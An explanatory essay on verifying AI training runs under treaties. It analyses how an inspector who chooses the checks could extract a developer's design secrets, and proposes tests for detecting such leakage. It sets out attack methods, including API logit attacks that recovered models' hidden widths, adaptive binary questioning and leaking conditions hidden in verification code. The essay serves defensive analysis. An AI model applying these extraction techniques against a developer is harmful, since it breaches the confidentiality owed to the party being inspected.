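# Inspector-chosen checks as a way to extract secrets in AI training verification

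## What AI training verification checks, and who chooses the checks

AI training verification refers to proposed methods for confirming that a developer trained an AI model within agreed rules. The rules might come from a treaty between rival states or from a domestic regulator. They might cap the computing power used to train a single model, forbid certain training data, or require safety tests before training continues. Compliance is hard to confirm because the evidence is in the model, the data and the code, which are the developer's most valuable files. A developer will not give those files to a rival government's inspectors, but the inspectors will not accept the developer's claims without evidence.

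Most proposals address the confidentiality worry with a program that reads the secret files and reports only whether the run passed or failed. This works only if the program tests compliance with the rules and nothing else. Whoever writes the program decides which fact about the files it reveals. An inspector allowed to choose any check could pick one that has little to do with the treaty but reveals something about how a competitor builds its models.

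### A compute limit as the running case

Suppose two states agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly three hundred times what OpenAI's GPT-3 used in 2020. The Prover is the developer whose run is inspected, or the state responsible for that developer. The Verifier is the party that receives the result of the inspection, or an inspectorate acting for that party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field written mostly at the research institute RAND, takes both terms from computer security.

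The statement under test, "total training compute is below 10²⁶ operations", is a predicate, meaning a yes/no statement about the Prover's secret data. The verdict is the pass or fail result. Very many models satisfy this predicate, and all the models and runs that the rules allow make up the compliant set. The Verifier should learn from a pass only that the run is in that set.

The Prover has to commit to the evidence before anyone can evaluate the predicate. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint (or hash) of the files. It does not reveal their contents, but it would change if the Prover later swapped in different files. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design for this in some detail. AI chips would save fingerprints of the model's weights (its learned numerical values) at random moments. The Prover would keep a "training transcript" containing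 the settings, the data in order and periodic copies of the weights, and would give the Verifier fingerprints of all of it.

A commitment shows that the files have not changed since the Prover made it, but not that they were accurate to begin with. So in Shavit's design, the Verifier picks segments of the transcript to re-run. Each re-run starts from one saved copy of the weights, applies the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next saved copy.

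Then comes the predicate itself. Training compute, as Baker and colleagues note, is a function of the model's architecture and its training data. For a standard language model a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D, with N ≈ 12 × L × h²

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (weights), D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, L the number of layers and h the hidden width, which is the length of the vector that the network passes from layer to layer. A model with 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192 has about 64 billion parameters. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, comfortably under the limit. The Verifier needs only the last comparison. A program that works this way, though, has to read L, h and D to get there.

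A zero-knowledge proof is one of the two main ways to run the program without showing the Verifier its inputs. The Prover does the calculation on its own machines and attaches a mathematical proof that the stated predicate holds for the committed data. The Verifier can check the proof but learns nothing else from it. In 2023, Shavit judged that such proofs could not efficiently cover the long sequences of weight updates in large-scale training, but thought they could be used for small facts, such as the distance between two saved copies of the weights.

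The alternative is a secure evaluation environment, a guarded computer that runs checks on the Prover's data and releases only an agreed output. Shavit's version is a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust. It has no outside connection and no permanent storage. Baker and colleagues also describe Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips that releases encrypted data only to one specific program and signs the result. They expect attackers could break current versions.

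Both techniques protect everything except the answer, but neither determines whether the question is a proper one. The same commitment, guarded computer and pass-or-fail output work equally well for checking that "total compute is below 10²⁶" or that "hidden width is above 8,000".

### The secrets within reach

The four kinds of design information that matter most here are hidden width, layer count, data mixture and training recipe. Hidden width and layer count together determine most of a model's size and shape. The data mixture is the proportion of code, web text, books, synthetic text and other material in the training data. The training recipe covers the remaining choices, including the learning settings, the order of the stages, and how much of the run used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

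Developers do withhold this information. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, and Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Because OpenAI's list includes training compute, even the check in the running case, which is about as innocuous as a treaty check could be, touches information that a leading developer has declined to publish.

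The evidence for hidden width is more direct, because researchers have extracted it and developers have reacted. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the hidden width of commercial models using only the paid API open to any customer. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its hidden vector, of length h, by a large matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores lies in a space of only h dimensions. An attacker can therefore collect lists until each new one is just a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is then h. The method came within one of the true width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

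OpenAI's API showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a "bias" to push chosen tokens up or down. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and reconstructed the full list of scores. They found hidden widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also recovered the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for an estimated $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

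The publication omits those last numbers because OpenAI asked the researchers to leave them out. It includes the three older widths only because OpenAI had already retired those models. The request is clear evidence that OpenAI thought a single integer about a model in service was worth keeping unpublished. OpenAI and Google also changed their APIs in response to the work, but those changes are ambiguous evidence, since the same attack can copy the whole final layer and the companies may have cared more about that.

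Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found much the same method and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. From nearly 6,000 outputs they got a raw reading between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true width to be 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the reading up. They think disclosing the width does providers little harm, because a competitor cannot use it to rebuild the final layer or improve its own model, and that it gives customers a way to detect unannounced changes.

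They may well be right about width alone. But they also inferred from it that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do. Knowing one design number narrows down the others, and an inspector who could ask for the width could then ask for the layer count.

Later work suggests that limiting what an interface returns makes extraction harder but doesn't necessarily stop it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered the bias setting and returned the probability of the single most likely token. That is enough to find a token's score by bisection, raising the bias on the token until the model picks it and lowering it until the model stops. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, needed only the identity of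 the chosen token. By exploiting rounding in the computer's arithmetic, they recovered a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 queries, given certain assumptions about that arithmetic and a known range for the scores. They tested recovery on 11 public models. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis one layer deeper into the network.

The bisection search is an example of adaptive questioning, in which the questioner uses earlier answers to choose each new question. An API customer can ask many such questions. Carlini and colleagues allowed for up to two million queries to get the width of ada. A treaty inspectorate would never have that many checks, but it would not need them, because a verification program has direct access to the architecture file, while an API customer has to infer the width from the model's behaviour.

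### Who picks the checks in the main proposals

Shavit leaves most of the choice of checks to the Verifier. The parties agree on the rules, which could concern total compute, properties of the training data, settings such as the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, scores on capability tests, or combinations of these, some of which are already part of the training recipe. Once the Verifier is satisfied that the transcript is genuine, it may compute "any functions of the training transcript that would determine its compliance" with the rules. Shavit sets no other limit on the functions and names nobody to judge whether a given function meets this one. The design specifies a pass-or-fail output for the test of whether the transcript is genuine, but no output format for the later functions.

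Shavit also sees an advantage in keeping some tests secret. Faking a transcript is riskier for a Prover who must commit to it before knowing how the Verifier will examine it, and Shavit points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods either. This is a good argument against cheats, but secrecy also prevents an honest Prover from reviewing the tests. The secret tests are meant to detect forged transcripts, not to judge compliance, but they run over the same data and on the same machines as the compliance tests.

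Shavit barely discusses a Verifier who misuses this freedom. Shavit notes that the scheme cannot reach small-scale training, which limits "overreach by authoritarian Verifiers", but this restricts whom a government can monitor, not what it can ask. Shavit also requires the system to protect proprietary information, and concludes that a Prover who goes through the procedure has disclosed none. This is true of the raw files, but it is true of the answers only if the Verifier chooses its functions honestly. Shavit calls the framework non-coercive because it depends on the Prover's continuing consent, but a Prover cannot easily refuse, since Shavit also treats a refusal to comply with the verification steps as a sign of guilt.

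Baker and colleagues propose running the Verifier's tests inside a program that both sides can examine beforehand, though the test questions could stay hidden from the Prover. In a footnote, they ask how a Prover can be sure that hidden questions will not extract more than they should, and they offer three answers. The tests could return very little, perhaps only a pass or fail. The approved program could restrict the tests, for instance by letting them run the model but not read individual weights at will. Or the Verifier could show the Prover more of the tests, at the risk of helping the Prover cheat on them.

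These measures are sensible but incomplete. A small output limits what one test can extract, but a series of tests can extract more (the amount is calculated in the next section). A ban on reading individual weights does not cover hidden width, which is not a weight. A Prover who sees the questions can object to a bad one only if the agreement provides for objections. Baker and colleagues also consider iterative testing by people or AI agents, which is a form of adaptive questioning, as an alternative to hard-coded tests. They acknowledge that human testers would make confidentiality harder. They also warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise power, and they call for guardrails.

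*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves more of the choice to both parties jointly. The survey covers three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed compute threshold, and verifying that test results come from the claimed model. The threshold stands in for risk because rules aimed at dangerous capabilities are harder to define. For model tests, the paper suggests secure hardware that would run only "mutually approved code", which would let the Prover veto the program. The executive summary plans for a cheating Prover, specifically a well-resourced state trying to evade verification.

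The three proposals therefore differ in what the Prover gets to approve. In Shavit's design, the Prover approves the rule. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, it approves the program around the tests, but possibly not the tests themselves. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, it approves the code that runs. A Prover who has agreed only to a rule has little protection, because many programs are compatible with a rule as short as "training compute must stay below the limit", and some of them would report information that the rule doesn't cover.

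### Where verification stands in late 2026

Verification of this kind is still a proposal, and no treaty yet lets one state run such checks on another's training runs. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

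The technology is unfinished too. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development. Two years later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes mechanisms that "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing before the two countries could settle on practical arrangements. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

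Even simple accounting is hard to protect against a determined cheat. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work in hours of chip time, but they argue that the basic version of this scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

Some components have been tried. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot was a cooperative exercise, which is very different from an inspection between rivals.

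There is no known documented case of an inspector using an AI training check to extract a developer's secrets, but this offers little reassurance because there are currently no treaty inspections in which it could happen. For now, anyone drafting such checks has to judge the risk from the design of the proposals and from the API attacks, in which outsiders recovered a number that OpenAI wanted to keep private, with far less access than an inspector would have.

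## Working out what a check reveals

A reviewer can work out what a check reveals, without knowing the Prover's secrets or guessing the Verifier's motives, by considering what verdict the check would give for every model and training run that the rules allow. If the verdict would always be the same, an honest Prover reveals only that it complied. If any two would get different verdicts, the result depends on something besides compliance, and the Verifier learns about that too.

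### The same-verdict test

In symbols, a predicate P passes the test if P(x) = P(y) for every pair x and y in the compliant set. The compute limit passes. Take two 80-layer models, one with a hidden width of 4,096 and the other with 32,768, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, they need about 9.7 × 10²³ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Both runs are under the 10²⁶ limit, even though the designs are very different. "Hidden width is above 8,000" fails because the rules allow widths on either side of 8,000.

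Computer scientists use the same idea for programs that have to release part of a secret. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands) gives the example of a program that may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, and nothing else. The program is safe if any two secret numbers of the same parity produce identical output. *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (Sabelfeld and Myers) generalises this by having the programmer mark certain expressions as "escape hatches". Two secrets that agree on all of those expressions must look the same to an outsider. In a treaty, the only escape hatch is whether the inspected party is complying.

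The test is about confidentiality and has no bearing on whether a check catches cheats, so a program that always returns "pass" satisfies it. It also protects only compliant Provers. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the same limit in warhead inspection. The system's guarantee of secrecy holds only if the host follows the protocol, and the paper suggests that the risk of exposure could deter cheating.

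Rejecting a check is easier than approving one, because a single pair of compliant runs with different verdicts is enough for a rejection, while approval needs an argument that covers every compliant run. The argument is short for the compute limit, since the verdict depends only on total compute and every compliant run is below the limit. More complicated predicates may need software. *ANOSY* (2022) describes a tool that tracks what an observer can infer from a series of yes/no queries. Each query splits the possible secrets into two groups, and the answer rules out one of them. Exact calculation is impossible in general, so the tool approximates the groups with ranges of numbers.

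### Why a false alarm is also a leak

Suppose the program that checks the compute limit estimates training compute as six times the number of training tokens times the model's total number of parameters. This is about right for a standard model but far too high for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. The program would count 2.4 × 10²⁶ and fail the model.

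A false alarm exposes an honest Prover to an accusation. It can also reveal a secret, even if nobody intended it to. Once the Verifier accepts that the run was legal, it can infer from the failure that the Prover probably uses a mixture of experts, which the Prover may have wanted to keep private. Unless the faulty program fails every compliant run, its verdicts distinguish some compliant runs from others. A pass therefore also reveals something, though less, because it rules out the designs that would have failed.

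Purely random errors are an exception. If a faulty instrument fails one honest Prover in a hundred, regardless of the Prover's design, the Verifier learns nothing about the design from a fail. To reveal nothing, a check with random errors must therefore give every member of the compliant set the same probability of passing. The device that Philippe and colleagues built meets this condition for matching objects. It compares a test object with a reference object by firing neutrons through each. The host "preloads" the detectors so that, for a matching object, every count is random noise around a number that both sides agreed beforehand. An inspector could generate such counts on her own, so she learns nothing from seeing them.

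A badly chosen tolerance can make a check's chance of a false alarm depend on the secret. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, 2020) works through a case with two legitimate objects, one containing caesium-137 and cobalt-60, the other caesium-137 and yttrium-88. The host wants to hide which one is in the container. An information barrier reports only whether the radiation count falls within an agreed window. The two objects average 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second, and an imitation averages 1,700. A narrow window around either legitimate rate would often fail the other object, so the result would hint at which object is inside. A wide window treats the two alike, but if it is too wide it also passes the imitation. Shavit's re-runs of training segments involve a similar choice. If the tolerance is too tight, honest runs that use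 low-precision arithmetic might fail more often than others.

How much a false alarm reveals also depends on how much the equipment displays. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the inspector sees a comparison image that is only noise if the warhead matches but shows where the two objects differ if it doesn't. This helps the inspector catch a host who has removed plutonium, as in a simulated case where 800 grams are missing, but it can also expose part of the design when a genuine warhead is slightly out of position. Sandia Lab News quotes a researcher on a similar device who says that a slight misalignment "could reveal outlines". According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*, reducing the data to a single number prevents anyone from recovering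 the design, even after a mistaken failure. Reporting only pass or fail, without details of the failure, similarly limits what a false alarm reveals.

### Finding the hidden width in eight answers

To see how much a series of checks can extract, suppose the Verifier assumes that the Prover's hidden width is a multiple of 128 between 4,096 and 32,768. That leaves (32,768 − 4,096) / 128 + 1 = 225 candidates. All are legal for an 80-layer model trained on 10 trillion tokens, so the compute check rules none of them out.

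Now let the Verifier choose each predicate after seeing the previous verdict. If the true width is 8,192, the questioning could go like this:

| Predicate | Verdict | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Width is at least 18,432 | Fail | 112 |
| Width is at least 11,264 | Fail | 56 |
| Width is at least 7,680 | Pass | 28 |
| Width is at least 9,472 | Fail | 14 |
| Width is at least 8,576 | Fail | 7 |
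| Width is at least 8,064 | Pass | 4 |
| Width is at least 8,320 | Fail | 2 |
| Width is at least 8,192 | Pass | 1 |

An inspector can identify any of the 225 widths with eight adaptive yes/no questions, because each question rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Seven questions would not always be enough, since their answers have only 128 possible combinations.

Sabelfeld and Myers describe a similar attack on an electronic wallet. The wallet's software is allowed to reveal whether the balance covers a given price, which a shop has good reason to know. By choosing a series of prices carefully, an attacker can learn the entire balance, one binary digit at a time. Sabelfeld and Sands give a simpler case, in which a policy lets a shop see up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase but does not specify who picks the digits. An attacker who picks different digits each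 time eventually learns the whole number. In both cases, each answer reveals little and seems reasonable to give, but an attacker who chooses the questions can learn the whole secret.

One remedy is to make the Verifier name all its predicates in advance. Eight fixed thresholds can produce only nine combinations of verdicts, because a model that is at least 18,432 wide is also at least 11,264 wide, so the verdicts place the width in one of nine ranges. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, each range holds 25 candidate widths, and a width of 8,192 falls in the range from 7,296 to 10,368. To be certain of identifying the exact width, the Verifier would need 224 fixed thresholds instead of eight adaptive ones.

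Fixing the thresholds is an improvement, but a Verifier who already suspects 8,192 can still set two thresholds, at 8,192 and 8,320. A pass on the lower one and a fail on the higher one confirm the guess exactly.

Fixed predicates also don't have to be thresholds. The Verifier can number the candidates from 0 to 224 and write each number with eight binary digits. A width of 8,192 is candidate 32, or 00100000. The Verifier then submits eight predicates in advance, starting with "the first binary digit of the candidate's number is 1" and continuing with the same predicate for each of the other digits. The eight verdicts give the candidate's number, so the Verifier again learns the exact width, without adapting any predicate to earlier verdicts. *Information theory and coding* (Sutera, 2019) presents the same method as a guessing game, taken from an earlier textbook by MacKay, in which six questions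 identify any whole number from 0 to 63. In its example, the answers yes, no, yes, no, yes, no give 42.

Nobody would agree to a treaty predicate that openly tested the third binary digit of a hidden width, but code can make such a condition much harder to recognise, as the next section explains. Fixing the list stops adaptive questioning, but the parties still have to apply the same-verdict test to every predicate on it. If they all pass, the length of the list is no longer a confidentiality problem, because the Verifier learns no more about an honest Prover's design from a thousand predicates that every compliant run satisfies than from one.

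The Verifier's starting knowledge determines how many questions it needs, so the figure of eight is not fixed. If it could assume the value was a multiple of 1,024, there would be 29 candidates and five questions would be enough. If it could assume a power of two, there would be four candidates and two questions would be enough. Answers already collected by another Verifier would also shorten the search by ruling out candidates.

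### Adding a condition to a legitimate check

A Verifier would struggle to justify a check on hidden width under a compute treaty. But it could add the width to a check that the treaty does need, using a predicate such as "compliant AND width at most N". The table shows how this works, along with the opposite construction, "compliant OR width above N".

| Training run | Compliant | Compliant AND width at most N | Compliant OR width above N |
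|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, width at most N | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compliant, width above N | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| In violation, width at most N | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In violation, width above N | Fail | Fail | Pass |

For a compliant Prover, the "compliant" half of the AND predicate is always true, so the verdict depends only on the model's width. A pass means that the width is at most N. A fail could mean either that the model is wider than N or that the run broke the rules. If the same committed files have already passed the plain compute check, the fail must mean that the model is wider than N.

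Under the OR predicate, by contrast, a compliant Prover passes whatever its model's width, so the Verifier learns nothing about the width and the predicate satisfies the same-verdict test. But in the bottom row, a developer that broke the limit passes because its model is wide. The Verifier's own reviewers should object to this loophole.

The AND predicate has a serious drawback for a Verifier that wants to be discreet, because it can return the answer "wider than N" only by failing a compliant Prover. That Prover knows it complied and has every reason to demand an explanation and an examination of the code.

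The Verifier could try to avoid this by setting N high enough that the Prover will probably pass, but then it learns little. Suppose it considers all 225 widths equally likely, and a run of passes has cut the list to 25. The chance of getting that far without a false fail was 25 in 225, or one in nine. The chance of identifying the exact width through passes alone is one in 225, however the Verifier chooses its questions. This gives the Prover some protection, but not complete protection. A Verifier might decide that a valuable secret is worth one false fail and blame the fail on a software fault, and even passes narrow the list somewhat.

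### What a zero-knowledge proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof does not solve this problem, because it still discloses that the predicate is true. If the predicate is "width is at most 8,192", that is exactly the fact the Prover wanted to hide. If the predicate is false, the Prover cannot hide that either, because it cannot produce a valid proof and the Verifier will notice that none has arrived.

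*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recent system for language models, leaves the auditor a lot of freedom. The auditor first fixes a scoring formula and a range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor chooses the text on which to score the model only after that. The developer computes the score and proves that it came from the committed weights, and the auditor accepts if the score is in the range. As with Shavit's secret tests, this order makes cheating harder, but the developer has to commit before it knows what text the auditor will choose.

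One use that Liang and colleagues suggest is a "membership check", in which the auditor submits a single passage and gets the model's loss on it, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. An unusually low loss is a common sign that the model memorised the passage during training. An inspector could use such checks to find out whether a rival trained on a particular database, and the proof would still fully meet the technical definition of zero-knowledge. For the parts of the computation that the prototype covers, a proof takes only 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

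The system is designed to guard against an auditor who follows the procedure but may try to recover the weights or training data from the proof. That threat is reasonable to defend against, but an inspector who can choose what to check has less need to extract secrets from the proof. The system does not protect hidden width, because the auditor knows the architecture from the start.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge, as a limitation, that their system reveals the model's architecture. A user sends "an arbitrary audit function", and the model's owner returns the output with a proof. The verifier learns nothing about the weights or data except that output. They say that owners and users should agree on which properties to test, but the cryptography works just as well for a function the owner would have refused.

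Other cryptographers state this boundary more explicitly. The auditing framework in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) accepts only functions from a permitted set, and its definition of secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from the audit's output. Lycklama and colleagues advise in a footnote that the functions be chosen with special care. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) points out that researchers usually just assume the data owners find the function acceptable, and that the ability to judge this is "currently limited".

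Baccarini and colleagues calculate how much one function, the average salary of a group, reveals about each member even when software computes it without showing anyone an individual salary. With at least five other honest contributors, an observer's uncertainty about one person's salary falls by less than 5%, and limiting the fall to 1% takes 24. Repeating the calculation with a partly different group reveals more. With only two people, each can work out the other's salary by subtracting their own from the total. An AI developer under inspection has less protection than the salary earners because the check concerns its model alone, so no other contributors' data obscures the result.

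### Measuring what the Verifier learns

The same-verdict test sorts checks into those that reveal only compliance and those that reveal more. It doesn't measure how much more. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure that they say could also apply outside arms control. It compares the inspector's beliefs before and after the inspection with the truth:

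Learning = D(truth ‖ beliefs before) − D(truth ‖ beliefs after)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two match. Learning is therefore how much the inspector's error has shrunk, in bits.

When the secret is a single number, the formula becomes much simpler:

Learning = log₂(probability given to the true value afterwards ÷ probability given to it before)

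One bit means the inspector now considers the true answer twice as likely as before. In the hidden-width example, a Verifier that starts with 225 equally likely candidates learns log₂ 225, or about 7.8 bits, from the eight adaptive questions. Eight evenly spaced fixed thresholds give it log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the plain compute check gives it zero.

A single pass-or-fail check can reveal more than one bit to the Verifier. Suppose the Verifier tests the predicate "width is exactly 8,192" and the Prover passes. The Verifier has now learned all 7.8 bits. It was very lucky to guess right, and a fail would have revealed almost nothing, but a Prover with that width has still lost its secret.

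How much the eight answers reveal also depends heavily on what the Verifier already believed. If it had given 8,192 a probability of one half, perhaps because of a leak, it would learn only one bit from them. If it had given 8,192 a probability of one in a thousand, it would learn about ten. The Prover usually doesn't know what probability the Verifier started with.

Macdonald and Kemp partly get around this by splitting the average learning into two parts. "Natural" learning comes from the real statistical link between the secret and the measurement. The owner can calculate it without knowing the inspector's beliefs, provided both sides understand the measurement process. "Corrective" learning comes from fixing the inspector's mistaken expectations. It has no general upper limit, but it is never negative, so the average total is at least as large as the natural part.

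This works well for warheads, which vary slightly from one to the next. It is less helpful for a single AI model, whose hidden width is one fixed number. Because the secret doesn't vary, the natural part of the Verifier's learning is zero however intrusive the check is. Macdonald and Kemp also get zero when the secret is the fixed average of a whole class of warheads. All of the learning is then corrective, so the Prover must again guess what the Verifier believes.

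The measure has a clear advantage over the more common approach, which counts any fall in the inspector's uncertainty as learning. Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads with one secret property each and let an inspector take up to 100 noisy measurements of every warhead. Across the simulated inspections, their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's estimate, compared with 0.45 for the uncertainty-based measure. In a second simulation, the owner scrambled the measurements with a secret key, and the inspector became steadily more confident in an estimate that was wrong by 9.5 on average, against a true average of 40. The uncertainty-based measure counted this as learning, while theirs fell in almost all cases.

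Reinhardt and colleagues deal with the Verifier's unknown beliefs by finding the worst case, the beliefs under which the verdict would reveal the most on average. For a pass-or-fail check without random errors, the worst case is zero bits if the check passes the same-verdict test and one bit if it fails. A reviewer can therefore apply the test without assuming anything about what the Verifier knows. The 2018 measure is more useful for comparing checks that fail the test, or noisy checks where some difference between compliant runs is unavoidable. A Prover can repeat the calculation for several guesses about the Verifier's beliefs, and can give different weights to hidden width, layer count and data mixture. Macdonald and Kemp expect owners to keep these weights private, since they show which secrets matter most.

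## Where verification code can carry a question

A program that everyone describes as a compute check can contain a question about hidden width in a constant, a test file or an error message, even if no predicate refers to width. A reviewer therefore has to examine every part of the program that the Verifier can set, including data as well as code.

### A compute check, clean and altered

The program below checks compliance with the limit of 10²⁶ operations. It confirms that the files match the Prover's commitment, estimates compute with the usual rule of thumb, and compares the result with the limit.

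```
LIMIT = 1e26
def check(spec, data, commitment):
    if fingerprint(spec, data) != commitment:
        return FAIL
    params = 12 * spec.layers * spec.width**2
    tokens = count_tokens(data)
    compute = 6 * params * tokens
    if compute >= LIMIT:
        return FAIL
    return PASS
```

For standard models that read each token once, the program satisfies the same-verdict test.

Changing the 6 to 154 makes the program overestimate compute about 26-fold. The treaty's limit is still in the first line, so a reader who compares the code with the treaty will find the right number. For a model with 80 layers trained on 10 trillion tokens, a width of 8,192 gives 9.9 × 10²⁵ and passes, while the next candidate width, 8,320, gives 1.02 × 10²⁶ and fails. A Verifier that already knows the layer count and the number of tokens therefore learns whether the width is above 8,192.

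Lowering the limit to 3.9 × 10²⁴ would have the same effect but would be easier to spot. An expert would probably notice the 154 too, because the formula is so well known. Real programs contain less familiar constants, such as the factor that converts chip-hours into operations, or the tolerance for rounding errors when the Verifier re-runs part of a computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern software can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if the Verifier knows the key factors that determine them, so checking those outputs would not need a tolerance. The Prover would have to report those factors, which would make the check simpler but reveal some information about the Prover's setup.

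The second change restores the 6 and adds a condition before the last line:

```
    if spec.width > 8192:
        return ERROR    # model size not supported
```

This looks like ordinary input validation, which real software needs. It also avoids the false fail that makes an AND predicate risky for a discreet Verifier. An honest Prover with a wider model gets an error message instead of an accusation, and may just wait for a new version of the software.

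### Changing what the program measures

A Verifier could also choose the constants honestly but change the quantity being checked. For example, a limit on "compute per token" is effectively a limit on model size, though it sounds like a small variation on a compute limit. By the rule of thumb, compute per token is six times the number of parameters.

Checks that run the model also need test material, and several systems let the auditor supply it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of the field, lists proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score "on inputs chosen by an auditor" among the main kinds of training audit. Liang and colleagues built a system of this kind, which could answer other questions besides its membership check on a single passage. They cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on unseen biomedical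 text from 1.32 to 0.99. The equivalent drop for computer science text was from 1.63 to 1.34. Their system can measure much smaller differences, so an auditor who submits biomedical passages and has a similar model for comparison could find out whether a developer has specialised in medicine.

Their fairness check is just as flexible. It subtracts the model's loss on one set of texts from its loss on another, a reasonable way to test whether the model serves two groups equally well. If the auditor takes the two sets from two publishers' archives, the difference may indicate whose archive the developer used. The result would be noisy, because one archive may be easier to predict, but the formula, proof and code are the same in both cases.

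Checks on the training data need either a list of forbidden material or a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a study of proposals to scan people's phones for illegal content, describes both approaches. In the first, a curator supplies fingerprints of known material and periodically updates the list, which changes what the scanning program looks for without changing the program itself. A treaty check for weapons-related training data would work in much the same way. If the list contained fingerprints of pages from a commercial database, the check would reveal whether the developer had used that database. A classifier trained to recognise computer code would reveal how much of the training data was code. A classifier is harder to review than a list because its weights don't show in readable form what it responds to.

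### Errors, inconclusive results and other outputs

The number of possible outputs limits how much one run can reveal about a secret with many equally likely values. A pass or fail result can reveal at most 1 bit on average, and adding "inconclusive" raises that limit to about 1.6 bits. A one-byte error code can reveal more, because its 256 values are enough to number all 225 candidate widths from the earlier example. A single run could therefore reveal the exact width through what looks like a software fault.

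Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in two-party computation, where two parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. According to *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015), a party that builds the encrypted program can alter it to output the other party's input, as long as the program keeps the external structure the other party expects to see. *Decentralized Certificate Authorities* (2017) examines a more efficient method in which the parties run the computation twice and compare the results. A cheat can build a program that works on some inputs and malfunctions on others, so whether the results match shows which group the other party's input belongs to. This reveals at most one bit, but the cheat can choose any yes/no question about the input. *McFIL* (2023) points out that the attack can extract another bit each time the program runs.

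The safest rule is to report every outcome other than a pass as a fail, without giving a reason. The added condition in the pseudocode would then become an ordinary AND predicate again, with the same risk of a protest. The rule counts equipment breakdowns against honest Provers, so a treaty that adopts it also needs a fair procedure for handling failures.

### A private specification and a public checker

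Using the same public program for everyone can close many of these hiding places. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design along these lines. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), earlier proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public proof or the program that verifies it encodes the procedure. The new design moves the procedure into a private file.

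The Prover first writes a training specification, which lists the operations in each layer with their dimensions, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the numerical precision, how the run selects its data, and how the chips communicate. Hidden width is in this file. Before training, the Prover publishes a single fingerprint:

commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting weights) )

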